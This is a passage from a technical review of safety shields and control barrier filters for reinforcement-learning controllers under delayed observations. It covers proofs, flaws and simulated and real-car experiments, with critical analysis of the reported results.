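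It also applies only to the controller used in step 3. If that controller continues to learn, the engineer has to repeat the search. For a human operator, whose choices nobody can compute in advance, Narasimhan and colleagues change step 3 to compute the lowest safety probability that any controller could have behind the shield. The result covers every controller, but the shield usually permits fewer actions.

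### What a single threshold gives up

A threshold shield does not track the risks the agent has already taken. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that amounts to a robot passing three hazards, each with a 10% chance of an accident. The robot can avoid either of the first two but not the third. It stays safe with probability 0.9 if it avoids both, 0.81 if it avoids one and 0.729 if it avoids neither.

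The robot could take one optional risk and still meet a target of 0.8. But both optional risks have the same value, 0.81, so a single threshold permits both or neither. For an unknown controller, the search has to forbid both. Heck and colleagues' "pessimistic" shield can permit one, because it tracks how much safer the agent has been than the worst possible agent. It blocks the first risk and, because the robot has avoided that one, permits the second.

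Better bookkeeping cannot remove the problem entirely. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability, and each room offers a harmless action and a fatal one. The target safety probability is 0.5. An agent that would choose the fatal action in only one of the rooms meets the target, so an ideal shield would not interfere with it. But when an agent proposes the fatal action in one room, the shield has no evidence of what the agent would have done in the other. If the shield permits the fatal action in both rooms, an agent that would choose it in both is certain to die. If the shield blocks the fatal action in either room, it interferes with an agent that would choose that action only there and therefore meets the target.

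Heck and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every target strictly between 0 and 1. A shield built from ρ_δ interferes as little as possible, but this result therefore has no counterpart for an overall target below 1. In their experiments, the pessimistic shield allowed the same actions as a classical shield, so it gave the agent no extra freedom. They also build less strict shields from logs of past behaviour. These shields give the agent more freedom as the logs grow, but may need a great many entries. They don't study delay, but their methods apply to any MDP, including the Delayed Communication MDP.

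### Collisions between readings

Narasimhan and colleagues count a state of the extended model as unsafe if its newest observed state is unsafe. Under a constant delay, this misses no unsafe states, because every state becomes the newest observed state in turn. Under a random delay, a drop in the delay from 2 to 0 skips two states, and a collision may have happened in one of them.

Suppose the newest reading shows a gap of 2 and is two steps old. Since then the robot has moved forward once and back once, and it now moves back again. The next reading is current. If the obstacle advances with probability 1/2 in each step, the forward move caused a collision with probability 1/2. But the new reading shows a gap of 0 only if the obstacle advanced in all three steps, which has probability 1/8. In the other collision cases, the gap is above 0 again by the time the reading arrives, so the calculation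 misses three quarters of all collisions.

Making unsafe states absorbing in the original MDP, before adding the delay, fixes this. A system that enters an unsafe state then stays unsafe, and the next reading shows it. Setting V to 0 for unsafe states of the extended model isn't enough, because a collision between two readings never appears as a state in that model. Its transition formula sums over all paths between the readings, including those that pass through a collision.

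This matters more for a minimum distance requirement than for a crash that stops both vehicles, because a car can come too close and then drop back. Both car experiments below use a minimum distance. Leaving unsafe states non-absorbing would also distort the comparison between the two delay models, because it would make the random model look safer than it is without affecting the constant model.

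With absorbing unsafe states, the theorem holds for safety.

### When the robot also has to arrive

Narasimhan and colleagues write that the method extends to tasks such as reaching a goal without a collision. For these tasks, V becomes the highest probability of reaching the goal safely, and the last step of the proof fails.

For example, a robot may be one step from its goal with nothing else moving. "Go" is certain to reach the goal, and the robot can still go after "Wait", so both actions have a value of 1. The shield therefore permits both at every threshold, including ε = 1. But a controller that always waits never reaches the goal, so its probability of success is 0, even though 1 was attainable.

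The search then runs out of thresholds, and the published pseudocode returns the initial shield, which permits every action in every state. An implementation should report failure instead.

One repair is to permit, at ε = 1, only the actions of a single strategy that achieves the highest probability of reaching the goal. Another is to set a deadline and include the remaining time in the state. Waiting then loses value as soon as it makes the robot likely to be late, and the original argument works again.

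### The simulated tests

Narasimhan and colleagues tested the shield in two simulations, with delays of up to three steps:

- On an 8 × 8 grid, a robot had 50 steps to get from one corner to the opposite one without meeting a moving obstacle. An episode counted as a win if it arrived, a loss if it collided and a draw otherwise.
- In car following, a car had to stay close to a leader for 100 seconds but never closer than 5 metres. The leader could change its speed by up to 0.2 m/s² and the follower by up to 0.5 m/s².

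In both, the shield checked a controller that had already learned the task. The table gives the size of each model and the time needed to compute Q:

| Delay model | Car states | Car time | Grid states | Grid time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 484 | 0.015 s | 8,192 | 1.7 s |
| Constant, 1 step | 2,420 | 0.044 s | 40,960 | 20 s |
| Constant, 2 steps | 12,100 | 0.30 s | 204,800 | 176 s |
| Constant, 3 steps | 60,500 | 2.2 s | 1,024,000 | 1,424 s |
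| Random, 0 to 3 steps | 75,504 | 34 s | 1,277,952 | 3,957 s |

Each stored action can take five values, so a constant delay multiplies the number of states by 5^δ. With a random delay the list may hold 0, 1, 2 or 3 actions, which gives 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 possible lists. The last row is exactly 156 times the first. Narasimhan and colleagues quote a looser bound, which is 864 times the first row for these models. Their bound includes lists with blanks in impossible places and lists that don't match the delay.

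The random-delay model has only 25% more states than the model with a constant delay of three steps, but computing its shield took almost three times as long on the grid and 16 times as long for the cars. This is probably because each state has many more possible successors when the delay can fall by any amount. The times also exclude the search for ε, which could require evaluating the controller up to 101 times with increments of 0.01. All this computation happens before the robot starts, and the largest finished shield took up less than 50 MB.

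Longer constant delays made the robots more cautious. Fewer start states had a safety probability above 0.95, the following car kept a greater distance, and some wins on the grid became draws. A higher target p had similar effects and led to fewer losses.

The goal on the grid was to avoid the obstacle until arriving, so a shield that raises the probability of arriving safely should, in the long run, produce more arrivals. The 50-step limit may explain why there were draws instead of wins, but so may the flaw that lets a robot postpone its arrival forever.

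Replacing the constant delay of 3 with a random delay of up to 3 recovered part of the lost performance. More start states were safe, the robot won more often and the car followed more closely. The delay in these simulations was rarely anything but 0, and planning for the worst delay is most wasteful on networks like that.

Narasimhan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the delay probabilities, but the random model also has the advantage of using fresh readings as soon as they arrive. Chen and colleagues' method does the same without probabilities, using a separate strategy for each age of the newest reading. Comparing the two methods would show how much the probabilities add.

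### The tests with real cars

The hardware test used two F1/10th cars, which are one-tenth-scale racing cars. The rear car sent its laser scans over Wi-Fi to a remote computer, which estimated the distance to the lead car and sent back a command. The rear car had to follow as closely as possible while staying at least 0.2 metres away.

The car broke this rule without a shield but kept to it with a shield for either constant or random delays. In the recorded run, the average distance was below 1.25 metres in the first 10 seconds, when the delay was under 100 ms, and about 1.5 metres once the delay had reached about 200 ms. The constant-delay shield did not intervene above roughly 2.25 metres.

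The car followed more closely with the random-delay shield than with the constant-delay one (p < 0.001). If the test compared distances from successive moments of the same runs, that p-value is too low, because a car's distance at one moment largely determines its distance at the next.

For the hardware shield, Narasimhan and colleagues set ε directly to 0.95. This is the per-step threshold that Cano Córdoba warns about in an example, so 0.95 does not measure the cars' overall safety, a figure the search could have supplied.

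In another test, five people drove the following car with a gamepad while watching delayed and often jittery video. The random-delay shield prevented collisions, and the car kept a greater distance when the delay was longer. But five runs without a collision are weak evidence that the shield meets a target safety probability. A car with a 55% chance of staying safe in each run would have a 5% chance of completing all five without a collision. Ruling out a safety probability below 95% with the same confidence would take 59 runs without a collision.

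### Unknown or changing probabilities

The guarantee depends on the model's probabilities being correct. Several papers from 2026 build shields for models with uncertain probabilities, but none covers delayed observations.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a fixed dataset. It replaces each estimated probability with an interval and computes the shield for the worst values within the intervals. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise requires the overall target to hold even when an adversary chooses the uncertain probabilities.

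The same idea would work for recorded network delays. Suppose a log contains 1,000 steps with a delay of 1, and the delay rose to 2 after 100 of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 14% for the true probability of a rise. With 100 steps and 10 rises, the interval is 0 to 24%. Long delays are the most dangerous and the rarest, so their intervals are the widest.

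*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that updates its estimates of the transition probabilities while the agent learns. The method assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The shield starts cautious, and the program recomputes it after a set number of episodes, 1,000 by default. The paper calls this number the "update delay", which is unrelated to delayed observations.

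The shield applies a threshold at each step, allowing a 5% risk over the next 100 steps. In a task with a risky road and a safe one, the final policy was never unsafe with the shield, but was unsafe in 40% of episodes without one. In a simulation of two aircraft, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% limit and slightly above the 7.3% without a shield. The agent had often flown one imperfect route early on, which made the route look safe in the data, and the shield then kept the agent on that route.

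Safety also depended on how many steps the shield looked ahead. In the road task, a shield that looked ahead 75 steps or fewer let the agent take the risky road, and 40% of episodes were unsafe. Delay would make this worse because, in the Delayed Communication MDP, a collision counts only when its reading arrives, which may be δ steps later. A shield that looks h steps ahead may therefore cover only h − δ steps of consequences.

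The Delayed Communication MDP fits the adaptive method's assumption well, because the designer knows how the delay can change but not how often it does. Learning delay probabilities is easier than learning the rest of the model. The adaptive method has to let the agent take some unshielded random actions, since otherwise it would never collect data on actions that the shield blocks. If the delay doesn't depend on the robot's actions, the robot can learn the delay probabilities from timestamps without risk, even while parked. Every step also adds data to the same few estimates, whereas the unchanged method would need separate data for each of the 6.4 million state-action pairs in the random-delay grid.

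The shield would still be stricter than necessary, because the usual interval calculation lets the worst-case delay probabilities differ from state to state, although the network has only one set. The adaptive method also assumes that the true probabilities never change. If the network becomes congested in the afternoon, thousands of readings from the morning will outweigh the new ones. Using only recent data would help, but it would widen the intervals.

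Heck and colleagues prove that adding permissions to a safe shield during a run can make the agent's behaviour unsafe, even if each version of the shield is safe by itself. Their procedure changes the shield only between runs.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* notes that delay patterns in practice are often unknown and change over time. It proposes training the agent on a wider range of delays than it is expected to meet. Agents trained this way did much better when test delays were shorter than training delays, and only slightly worse when they were longer. This training makes the agent's performance less sensitive to network delays but does not guarantee safety.

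## Delay-aware safety filters for continuous motion

The shields described so far need a finite set of states and discrete time steps, so an engineer who uses one for a car or a drone has to divide position, speed and time into cells. Control engineers have developed safety filters that work with the continuous quantities directly. With these filters, the effect of late data can be measured as a distance.

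A car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 2 seconds and 10 m to stop. A pedestrian approaching at up to 2 m/s can cover 4 m in that time, so the car must start braking at a gap of at least 14 m to avoid a collision while it is moving. If the data are 0.4 s old, the car has since travelled 4 m and the pedestrian up to 0.8 m, so the car must start braking at a measured gap of at least 18.8 m.

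In general, for a car at speed v with braking rate b, a pedestrian speed of at most w and a delay of τ seconds:

required reading = v²/(2b) + wv/b + τ(v + w)

The last term assumes that the car has kept a constant speed since the reading. If the car has been braking fully for those 0.4 s, a reading of 14 m is enough. If it has been accelerating at 2 m/s², the reading must be at least 20.9 m. A filter for continuous motion therefore has to store recent commands, as a delay-resilient shield does in its action register.

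### Keeping the margin from shrinking too fast

A control barrier function h assigns each state x a safety margin, which is positive inside the safe region and 0 at its edge. For the car, the margin can be the gap minus the distance the car needs with current data:

h = gap − v²/(2b) − wv/b

At 10 m/s and a gap of 20 m, h is 6 m. The filter permits a control input u, here the car's acceleration, if

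ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A common choice is α(h) = γh for some positive number γ. A small margin can then shrink only slowly, and a margin of 0 can't shrink at all. If the controller proposes an input that fails the test, the filter substitutes the closest input that passes, so it works like a post-shield.

With the pedestrian approaching at full speed, the inequality becomes u ≤ b(γh/(v + w) − 1). At 10 m/s and γ = 1 per second, this gives:

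| Gap | Margin h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 26 m | 12 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 20 m | 6 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 14 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

With γ = 2, the car could hold its speed until the gap was 20 m and would then have to brake more sharply. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes the extreme case, a filter that accepts every command inside the safe region and takes over at the boundary. This filter is the closest counterpart to a maximally permissive shield. A barrier filter intervenes earlier, so braking is smoother but the controller has less freedom.

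Computers issue commands in steps, so there is also a version for discrete time. In *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025), the margin after each step must be at least a fixed fraction of the margin before it. This keeps the margin from going negative at the steps, but not necessarily between them.

The algorithm for safety games computes the winning region itself, whereas a barrier filter requires the designer to supply h and show that some available input always satisfies the inequality. For the car, full braking always satisfies it. The gap alone would not work as the margin because it ignores the car's speed. Molnar, Kiss and colleagues (2021) note in *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* that checking a proposed h is difficult when the inputs have limits, as brakes do.

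Old data make this filter fail in the same way as an ordinary shield. When the measured gap is 18.8 m, the filter calculates a margin of 4.8 m and requires braking at 3 m/s². If the data are 0.4 s old, the true gap may be 14 m, where only full braking is safe.

### Acting on a predicted state

Suppose commands take effect τ seconds late. The filter of Molnar and colleagues starts from the current state, applies the commands issued during the last τ seconds to a model of the system and calculates the state x_p in which a new command will take effect. It then applies the usual test to that state:

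ḣ(x_p, u) ≥ −α(h(x_p))

The filter can act on the predicted state because that state follows the same equations of motion as a system without delay, so the theorem for undelayed systems applies to it. The filter can't influence the first τ seconds, where τ is the delay, so the commands already sent must keep the system safe without it. The same is true of the opening moves in a delayed game, which are chosen before any observation arrives.

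When measurements are late instead, the filter predicts the present from an old state. Molnár, Singletary and colleagues (2020) did this for COVID-19 in the United States in *Safety-Critical Control of Compartmental Epidemiological Models with Measurement Delays*. They estimated that case numbers lagged 11 days behind infections. In mid-March 2020, the infected population grew from a few thousand to more than a hundred thousand within 11 days. Their controller sets the strength of social distancing to keep infections below a limit.

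The limit holds if the prediction is exact. If the prediction is wrong by at most a known amount, the controller guarantees only a looser limit. In one example, the limit is 200,000 infected people. With that example's parameters, an error of 0.01 in the strength of the measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, would loosen the guaranteed limit to about 240,000. The simulations contained no such error, because the predictor used the same model and delay as the simulated epidemic.

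### Predicting what others will do

A filter can calculate its own car's motion from stored commands, but it has no record of what other drivers or pedestrians have decided. Molnar and colleagues (2021) therefore add the state of the surroundings to the barrier function and require a bound on the prediction error. The filter subtracts from its safety test the largest change that an error within this bound could cause. As long as the bound is correct, the safety guarantee still holds for the original safe region. The bound serves the same purpose as the forward set in a delayed game.

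They tested this in a simulation of a car following a human driver, with a delay of 1 s:

- Without prediction, the filter failed even while the leader drove at constant speed.
- A filter that predicted constant speed for the leader worked until the leader braked at 2 m/s², and then failed.
- A filter that allowed for braking at up to 2.5 m/s² kept the car safe throughout.

In the last case, the follower's estimate of the leader may be wrong by 2.5 m/s in speed and 1.25 m in position after one second. With this simulation's parameters, the follower needs about 2.1 m more distance before it may hold the leader's speed. A longer delay requires even more distance, because the position error grows with the square of the delay. If the leader braked harder than 2.5 m/s², the guarantee would no longer apply.

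Delay can also change how a robot avoids an obstacle. In the same paper, a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle, had to pass under a moving obstacle with no manoeuvre programmed in advance. With no delay, it leaned back. With a delay of 0.1 s and the unmodified filter, it hit the obstacle. When the filter included prediction and an allowance for error, the Segway reversed to gain room and then leaned forward under the obstacle.

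### When the delay itself is uncertain

Using a predictor requires knowing how far ahead to predict. In *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026) address this together with limits on the brakes. A filter that acts late has to brake harder than one that acts early, so there may be no command that both keeps the distance and stays within the brake limit. The paper derives a condition under which such a command always exists.

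In their simulation, a car at 20 m/s approached another car 105 m ahead that was driving at a steady 14 m/s. Commands took 1.2 s to take effect, and the approaching car could accelerate or brake at no more than 1.96 m/s². It broke both the distance rule and the acceleration limit without prediction, but kept to both with an exact prediction. With that prediction, the filter issued each command 1.2 s sooner than an undelayed filter would have, so the car moved as if there were no delay.

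Kiss and colleagues then set the delay assumed by the predictor to only 0.6 s. At the initial closing speed of 6 m/s, this puts the predicted gap off by 3.6 m, and the car broke the distance rule. With an extra margin, concentrated near the edge of the safe region, the car stayed within both limits again. The full guarantee holds only while the error's effect on the commands stays below a level that the engineer sets in advance. Above that level, the filter guarantees only that the car stays within a larger region. The lead car kept a constant speed, so the simulation tested errors in the delay but not errors in predicting the lead car's motion.

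A filter that must allow for a wide range of possible delays is very cautious. Kim, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Conservatism in Safety-Critical Control for Input-Delayed Systems via Adaptive Delay Estimation*, narrow the range while the system runs by ruling out delays that don't fit the observed motion. In a simulation of one truck following another, with delays from 0.1 to 0.5 s, this cut the average margin from 4.39 to 0.51 m, a reduction of 88%, although the paper reports 99.78%. The range can't shrink while the command is constant, because every delay would then produce the same motion. It also never widens again, so the method depends on the delay staying constant.

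Solving the filter's optimisation problem takes time too. *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that starts each computation while the safety margin is still large enough to last until the result takes effect. In a simulated spacecraft approach, this filter maintained safety with fewer computations than one that recomputed at regular intervals.

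A safety filter's performance with noisy data may not predict its performance with late data. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) compares several filters on a simulated humanoid robot. One filter's performance deteriorated sharply when distance readings were noisy, but it had the fewest collisions when obstacle positions were late.

### Systems that depend on their own past

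Prediction removes a delay in commands or measurements, but some systems have delays in their own dynamics. In traffic, for example, each driver reacts to what the car ahead did a moment ago. Kiss, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functionals*, treat the whole recent history as the state and calculate the margin from it. The state is then a function of time, which generally can't be described by a finite list of numbers.

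Barrier certificates are functions that prove a system can't reach an unsafe state. In *Switching Controller Synthesis for Delay Hybrid Systems under Perturbations*, Bai, Xia and colleagues (2021) credit earlier work by Prajna and Jadbabaie with extending these certificates to systems with delays. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Polynomial Time-Delayed Systems* (2026) also accounts for random disturbances and guarantees a minimum probability of staying safe over a fixed period.

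Bai and colleagues introduced delay hybrid automata, which combine continuous motion with switches between modes and allow delays in both. In their example, a heater must keep a water tank between 20 and 90 degrees. The temperature depends on its earlier values because the water has to flow through pipes, and commands to switch the heater take effect late. Their method tightens the conditions for staying in each mode and for switching until every remaining behaviour is safe. They considered it unclear whether Chen and colleagues' algorithm for discrete games could extend to such systems.

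### Timed games under delayed control

*You May Delay, but Time Will Not* extends delayed games to continuous time, but not to continuous position or speed. The model is a graph, whose nodes are called locations, and a set of clocks that all run at the same rate. Conditions on the clocks determine when play may or must move to another location. The controller can only schedule actions, each with a delay from a finite list, and an action takes effect when its countdown reaches zero.

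In a game with steps, the agent chooses one action per step, so at most δ actions are pending. In continuous time, a controller could schedule any number of actions within a second. This is why no algorithm can solve every continuous-time game with delay. The proof uses the pending actions to simulate a simple computer with two counters, storing each counter as the number of pending actions of a separate type. Whenever an action takes effect, the controller schedules it again, which preserves the count. An algorithm that solved all these games could therefore determine whether any given program ever stops, which is impossible. The proof needs only one clock and one delay, and it holds for safety objectives even when the environment has no moves.

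If the number of pending actions is limited, giving each pending action its own clock reduces the problem to an ordinary timed game. The paper's algorithm takes at most doubly exponential time. The paper's lower bound for the problem is only exponential, so the exact complexity remains open. Existing tools such as UPPAAL can solve the resulting games in principle, but the paper reports no running times.

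The machine's timing often determines how many orders can be pending at once. On the paper's conveyor belt, the controller must wait at least 8 seconds between orders and the longest delay is 22 seconds, so the paper's formula gives a limit of four pending orders. With that limit, the paper's general bound on the model's growth is a factor of 810,000, but only 633 combinations of clocks, actions and delays are valid.

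In continuous time, the engineer must therefore limit how often the agent can issue commands. The theorems establish when a single winning strategy exists, but a shield needs the set of all safe actions. The natural approach would be to permit every scheduling choice that stays in the winning region of the ordinary timed game, as in the discrete case, but the paper doesn't construct such a shield.

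### Choosing between the methods

| | Discretised game | Barrier filter with prediction | Timed game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Avoiding unsafe states | Keeping margins at 0 or above | Avoiding unsafe states, reaching targets, meeting deadlines |
| Delays | Up to δ steps, constant or varying | A known delay, or an estimate with bounded error | A finite list of delays, with limited pending actions |
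| Work in advance | Grows exponentially with δ in the worst case | Finding and checking h | Doubly exponential in the worst case |
| Work while running | Looking up a table | Predicting and solving a small optimisation problem | Looking up a strategy |
| Sources of error | Cells and time steps | Prediction and the model of motion | Cells for position and speed, but not timing |

Games are better suited than barrier functions to rules with logical conditions. For example, the rule that the water-tank valve must stay open for three seconds is easy to describe with a clock or a counter, but awkward to express as a smooth margin. Solving a game can also show that no shield exists under its model, which failing to find a barrier function does not.

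Barrier filters work better than game-based shields when delays are long and there are many continuous quantities. For the intersection model, a delay of 5 s gives a reduced game with 68 billion pairs, while a barrier filter only has to predict 5 s ahead. The filter still needs little computation, but the allowance for other agents may become so large that the car can hardly move.

In the car and pedestrian example, discretisation raises the reading the shield requires. With half-second steps, the delay of 0.4 s becomes 0.5 s, and the required reading rises from 18.8 to 20 m. If the model also rounds the gap down to a whole metre after every step, the requirement rises to 22 m. With steps of 0.1 s and the same one-metre cells, it rises to 32 m, because the model rounds five times as often. Rounding the gap up would remove this excess but could make the shield permit a crash. Cano Córdoba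 and colleagues found discretisation errors when they tested their shields in the driving simulator CARLA.

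## What delay costs: experiments in a gridworld and a driving simulator

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their delay-resilient shields in the driving simulator CARLA and in a small gridworld, where they could count what an agent loses with each step of delay. Cano Córdoba's thesis covers the same experiments and adds gridworld results for a pre-shield.

### Collecting treasure near a chasing child

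The gridworld extends Chen and colleagues' game of a robot avoiding a child. Walls form four dead ends. The child moves one cell per step and chases the robot, with some randomness. The robot has 25 moves, which take it up to two cells in a straight line, one cell diagonally or three cells in an L shape, or leave it in place. The team gave it this extra speed to compensate for the delay. The robot scores a point for each treasure it collects. There is one treasure at a time, and a new one appears at random after each is collected.

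In open space, the child may be on any of 4 cells after one unseen step, 9 after two and 16 after three. The shield has to keep the robot off all of them and preserve an escape route for later. Each figure below is an average over 100 plays of 2,000 steps:

| | δ = 0 | δ = 1 | δ = 2 | δ = 3 | Change from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, pre-shield | 50.1 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 30.2 | −40% |
| Score, robustness rule | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 | −37% |
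| Score, controllability rule | 41.3 | 33.9 | 31.8 | 27.5 | −33% |
| Interventions, pre-shield | 117.4 | 150.4 | 160.1 | 182.2 | +55% |
| Interventions, robustness rule | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 | +34% |
| Interventions, controllability rule | 85.0 | 95.9 | 106.9 | 122.7 | +44% |

The pre-shielded robot loses 19.9 points between δ = 0 and δ = 3, most of them (14.1) with the first step of delay, at δ = 1. This is probably because a robot with current readings can pass close to the child, but it can no longer do so once the child's position is even slightly uncertain.

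At δ = 3, the pre-shield intervenes only about once every 11 steps, yet the robot needs 66 steps per treasure instead of 40. One blocked move can force a long detour, so the number of interventions is a poor measure of how much they slow the robot.

The pre-shield scores higher than the post-shields but intervenes more often, although all three permit the same actions. The difference probably comes from how the robot's move is chosen after a block. With the pre-shield, the robot picks the safe move that best suits its route. This keeps it on course but also close to the child, where the shield is likely to block its next preferred move as well. The post-shields' replacement rules favour states with more slack, so they tend to move the robot away from the child, which gives it more room but means it collects less treasure.

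The way interventions are counted may also contribute. A program can detect when a post-shield changes an action, but for a pre-shield it has to infer what the robot would otherwise have done. Suppose the robot tosses a coin to choose between a safe move and an unsafe one. If the program counts an intervention whenever the pre-shield forbids a possible choice, it counts one every time, while a post-shield changes the action only half the time. Cano Córdoba defines interference formally but doesn't explain how the program counted it during a play.

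The controllability rule needs 6 to 11% fewer interventions than the robustness rule at delays up to 2, but its advantage disappears at δ = 3. The cutoff of 3 in these experiments can explain this, because a shield for δ = 3 keeps the system in states that all have the top score, so a tie-break decides between the permitted actions. A higher cutoff would make the comparison fairer, but with 25 moves and a full register, each further step of delay multiplies the number of registers by 25.

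Neither publication gives the spread of the results, so the small differences in score between the two replacement rules may be noise. They also don't report the robot's score without a shield, so the table shows how the score lost to shielding grows with delay, but not how much is already lost at δ = 0. The published game also checks for a collision only where a move ends, so a two-cell move could take the robot through the child.

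### Cars at a crossing and pedestrians at a crosswalk

For the driving tests, Cano Córdoba and colleagues made CARLA's built-in autonomous driver more reckless. They assumed stronger acceleration and weaker braking than the simulated cars have, to cover the gap between the game's cells and the cars' continuous motion.

In one scenario, two cars approach a crossing without signals, and the shield controls one of them. The team used the intersection model from the earlier sections, which divides the 100 m before the crossing into 2 m steps and lets the cars accelerate or brake at 2 m/s².

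When observations aren't delayed, the shielded car brakes continuously until it is out of danger. As the delay grows, the shield steps in earlier and acts over a longer period. It also switches on and off several times in one run, especially at longer delays. Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute this switching to braking for worst cases that don't happen. The shield brakes because the other car might have used its pedals in the most dangerous way during the steps not yet observed. When later readings show that it didn't, the shield releases the brake. The reckless driver then accelerates again, and the shield soon has to brake again.

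This would be unpleasant for passengers. Going from full acceleration to braking within one half-second step changes the model's acceleration by 4 m/s², which is a jerk of 8 m/s³. Cano and colleagues have since developed shields that can also limit acceleration and jerk. To limit jerk, a shield must store the last three positions. Their shields use current states, so a version for delayed observations would have to store those positions as well as the action register.

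The second scenario has a pedestrian near a crosswalk, who can move 1 m per half-second step. A state is unsafe if all three of these conditions hold:

- The car is moving faster than 2 m/s.
- It is less than 5 m from the pedestrian.
- The pedestrian is closer to the crosswalk than the car is.

The modelled car needs 4 seconds and 24 m to slow from 10 m/s to 2 m/s. The pedestrian can come 8 m closer in that time, so the car must start braking about 37 m away. If the car has kept its speed since the last reading, each half-second of delay adds 6 m to that distance, which reaches 55 m at δ = 3. In the simulator, too, the shield steps in at greater distances as the delay grows.

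### Time to compute the shields

The team computed the driving shields on a desktop computer with 32 GB of memory:

| δ | Delay | Crossing | Crosswalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 1.5 s | 0.8 s |
| 1 | 0.5 s | 13 s | 9 s |
| 2 | 1 s | 48 s | 34 s |
| 3 | 1.5 s | 167 s | 119 s |

After the first step of delay, each further step multiplies the computation time by about 3.5, slightly more than the threefold growth in registers. If that continued, the crossing shield would take 34 minutes to compute for a delay of 2.5 s and 12 days for 5 s. Memory would run out first, because the 68 billion entries for a 5-second delay wouldn't fit in 32 GB even at one byte each. The finished shield is a lookup table, and Cano Córdoba and colleagues describe the time it adds while driving as negligible.

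### How much the clean record proves

The shields prevented collisions in every driving scenario that Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried. The researchers varied the starting positions and speeds but don't state the number of runs. If they had drawn the starting conditions at random, 20 runs without a collision would still be compatible with a collision rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. With 300 such runs, the limit would be 1%.

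The experiments also lack a control in which an ordinary shield receives the same delayed observations. Because the model overestimates acceleration and underestimates braking, an ordinary shield might also have avoided every collision. The absence of collisions is therefore consistent with the theory, but doesn't show that accounting for the delay prevented them.

Another problem is that both publications define a collision at the crossing as a state in which the two cars are equally far from it. Taken literally, this includes two cars on different roads, each 50 m away, but not a car in the middle of the crossing and another 2 m short of it, where real cars would overlap. A workable condition would require both cars to be within a few metres of the crossing at once. The printed formula may be a slip or a shorthand. Cano Córdoba links to a repository with the source code and videos of the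 driving tests, and the code should show which condition the shield used.

A car moving at 2 m/s (about 7 km/h) or less never violates the crosswalk rule, even if it touches the pedestrian. A result of no violations in that scenario therefore doesn't rule out contact.

The thesis also gives two accounts of how the crossing shield chooses replacement actions. In one, it maximises robustness, and in the other, it follows the fixed ranking that puts braking first. The two rules can select different actions, for instance when accelerating would clear the crossing sooner. The choice of rule affects how hard the shield brakes and how soon it intervenes again, so the on-off switching may be partly due to the replacement rule as well as the delay.

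Both publications report that the system occasionally reached states where the shield permitted no action, and attribute this to discretisation errors. The cells are coarse for slow traffic, since a car at 1 m/s covers half a metre per step, a quarter of a cell. If the program rounds to the nearest cell, such a car never moves in the model, and if it allows for both neighbouring cells, the uncertainty grows with every step. By comparison, three unseen steps of pedal use can shift the other car by at most 2.25 m from its constant-speed position, so rounding could matter as much as the delay.

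These states are more serious than the lack of violations suggests. Within its model, a shield always has at least one permitted action, so the simulator must have done something the model excludes. The guarantee therefore no longer applied, and it can't explain why no violation followed. Cano Córdoba acknowledges that the shield's behaviour is undefined in such cases.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a newer tool that permits only the least risky actions when none is safe enough, as the shields for random delays do. This fallback works with probabilities, but in a pure worst-case game every action outside the winning region has a risk of 1, so it would permit all of them. A worst-case shield needs some other ranking, such as the number of steps before the environment can force a crash.

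Cano Córdoba expects a finer model to make the discretisation errors negligible. With cells of 1 m instead of 2 m, the crossing model would have about four times as many states, and the shield for δ = 3 would take roughly 11 minutes to compute. That seems feasible, but he doesn't report trying it.

### Is the caution worth its price?

Cano Córdoba concludes that the method isn't ready for practical use. Apart from the undefined behaviour outside the model, his main concerns are that the model has no probabilities, that engineers have to tune it by hand for each application, and that preparing for the worst case can make a system less useful and less trusted by its users. Delay makes this last problem worse. He also questions whether worst-case shields are viable.

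In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) also note that a shield may be too conservative, and suggest that it can be switched off after the early stages of learning. Their agents remained safe without it in experiments, though this is not guaranteed.

But the algorithm does not make the shield stricter than necessary, because ρ_δ permits everything that can be safely permitted under the given model, delay and memory. Loosening the shield therefore requires changing the model or accepting some risk.

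Changing the model is the better place to start. The model used for the CARLA shields has weaker brakes than the real cars, coarse cells and another driver who can use the pedals in any way. Measured braking data and smaller cells would let the shields allow some more actions without reducing safety. Tighter limits on the other driver would let them allow even more, but the guarantee would then hold only if that driver stayed within those limits.

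Shields for random delays also give the agent back some freedom, by accepting some risk. But the engineer then needs reliable probabilities for rare events, which are the hardest to estimate. A worst-case shield doesn't require any probabilities, which is a strong argument for using one where a collision could kill someone. The argument is weaker if the real system behaves in ways the model doesn't allow, as occasionally happened in CARLA.

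Caution is also needed more often in the gridworld than at the crossing. In the gridworld, the child does hunt the robot, so the robot gives up treasure to avoid a danger that actually arises. At the crossing, the worst case often does not occur, and much of the early braking turns out to be unnecessary.

### Measuring permissiveness

The simplest measure of permissiveness is the share of actions the shield permits, averaged over all pairs of an observed state and a register. Even this depends on what one counts. For the robot and obstacle from the earlier sections, with gaps from 1 to 10:

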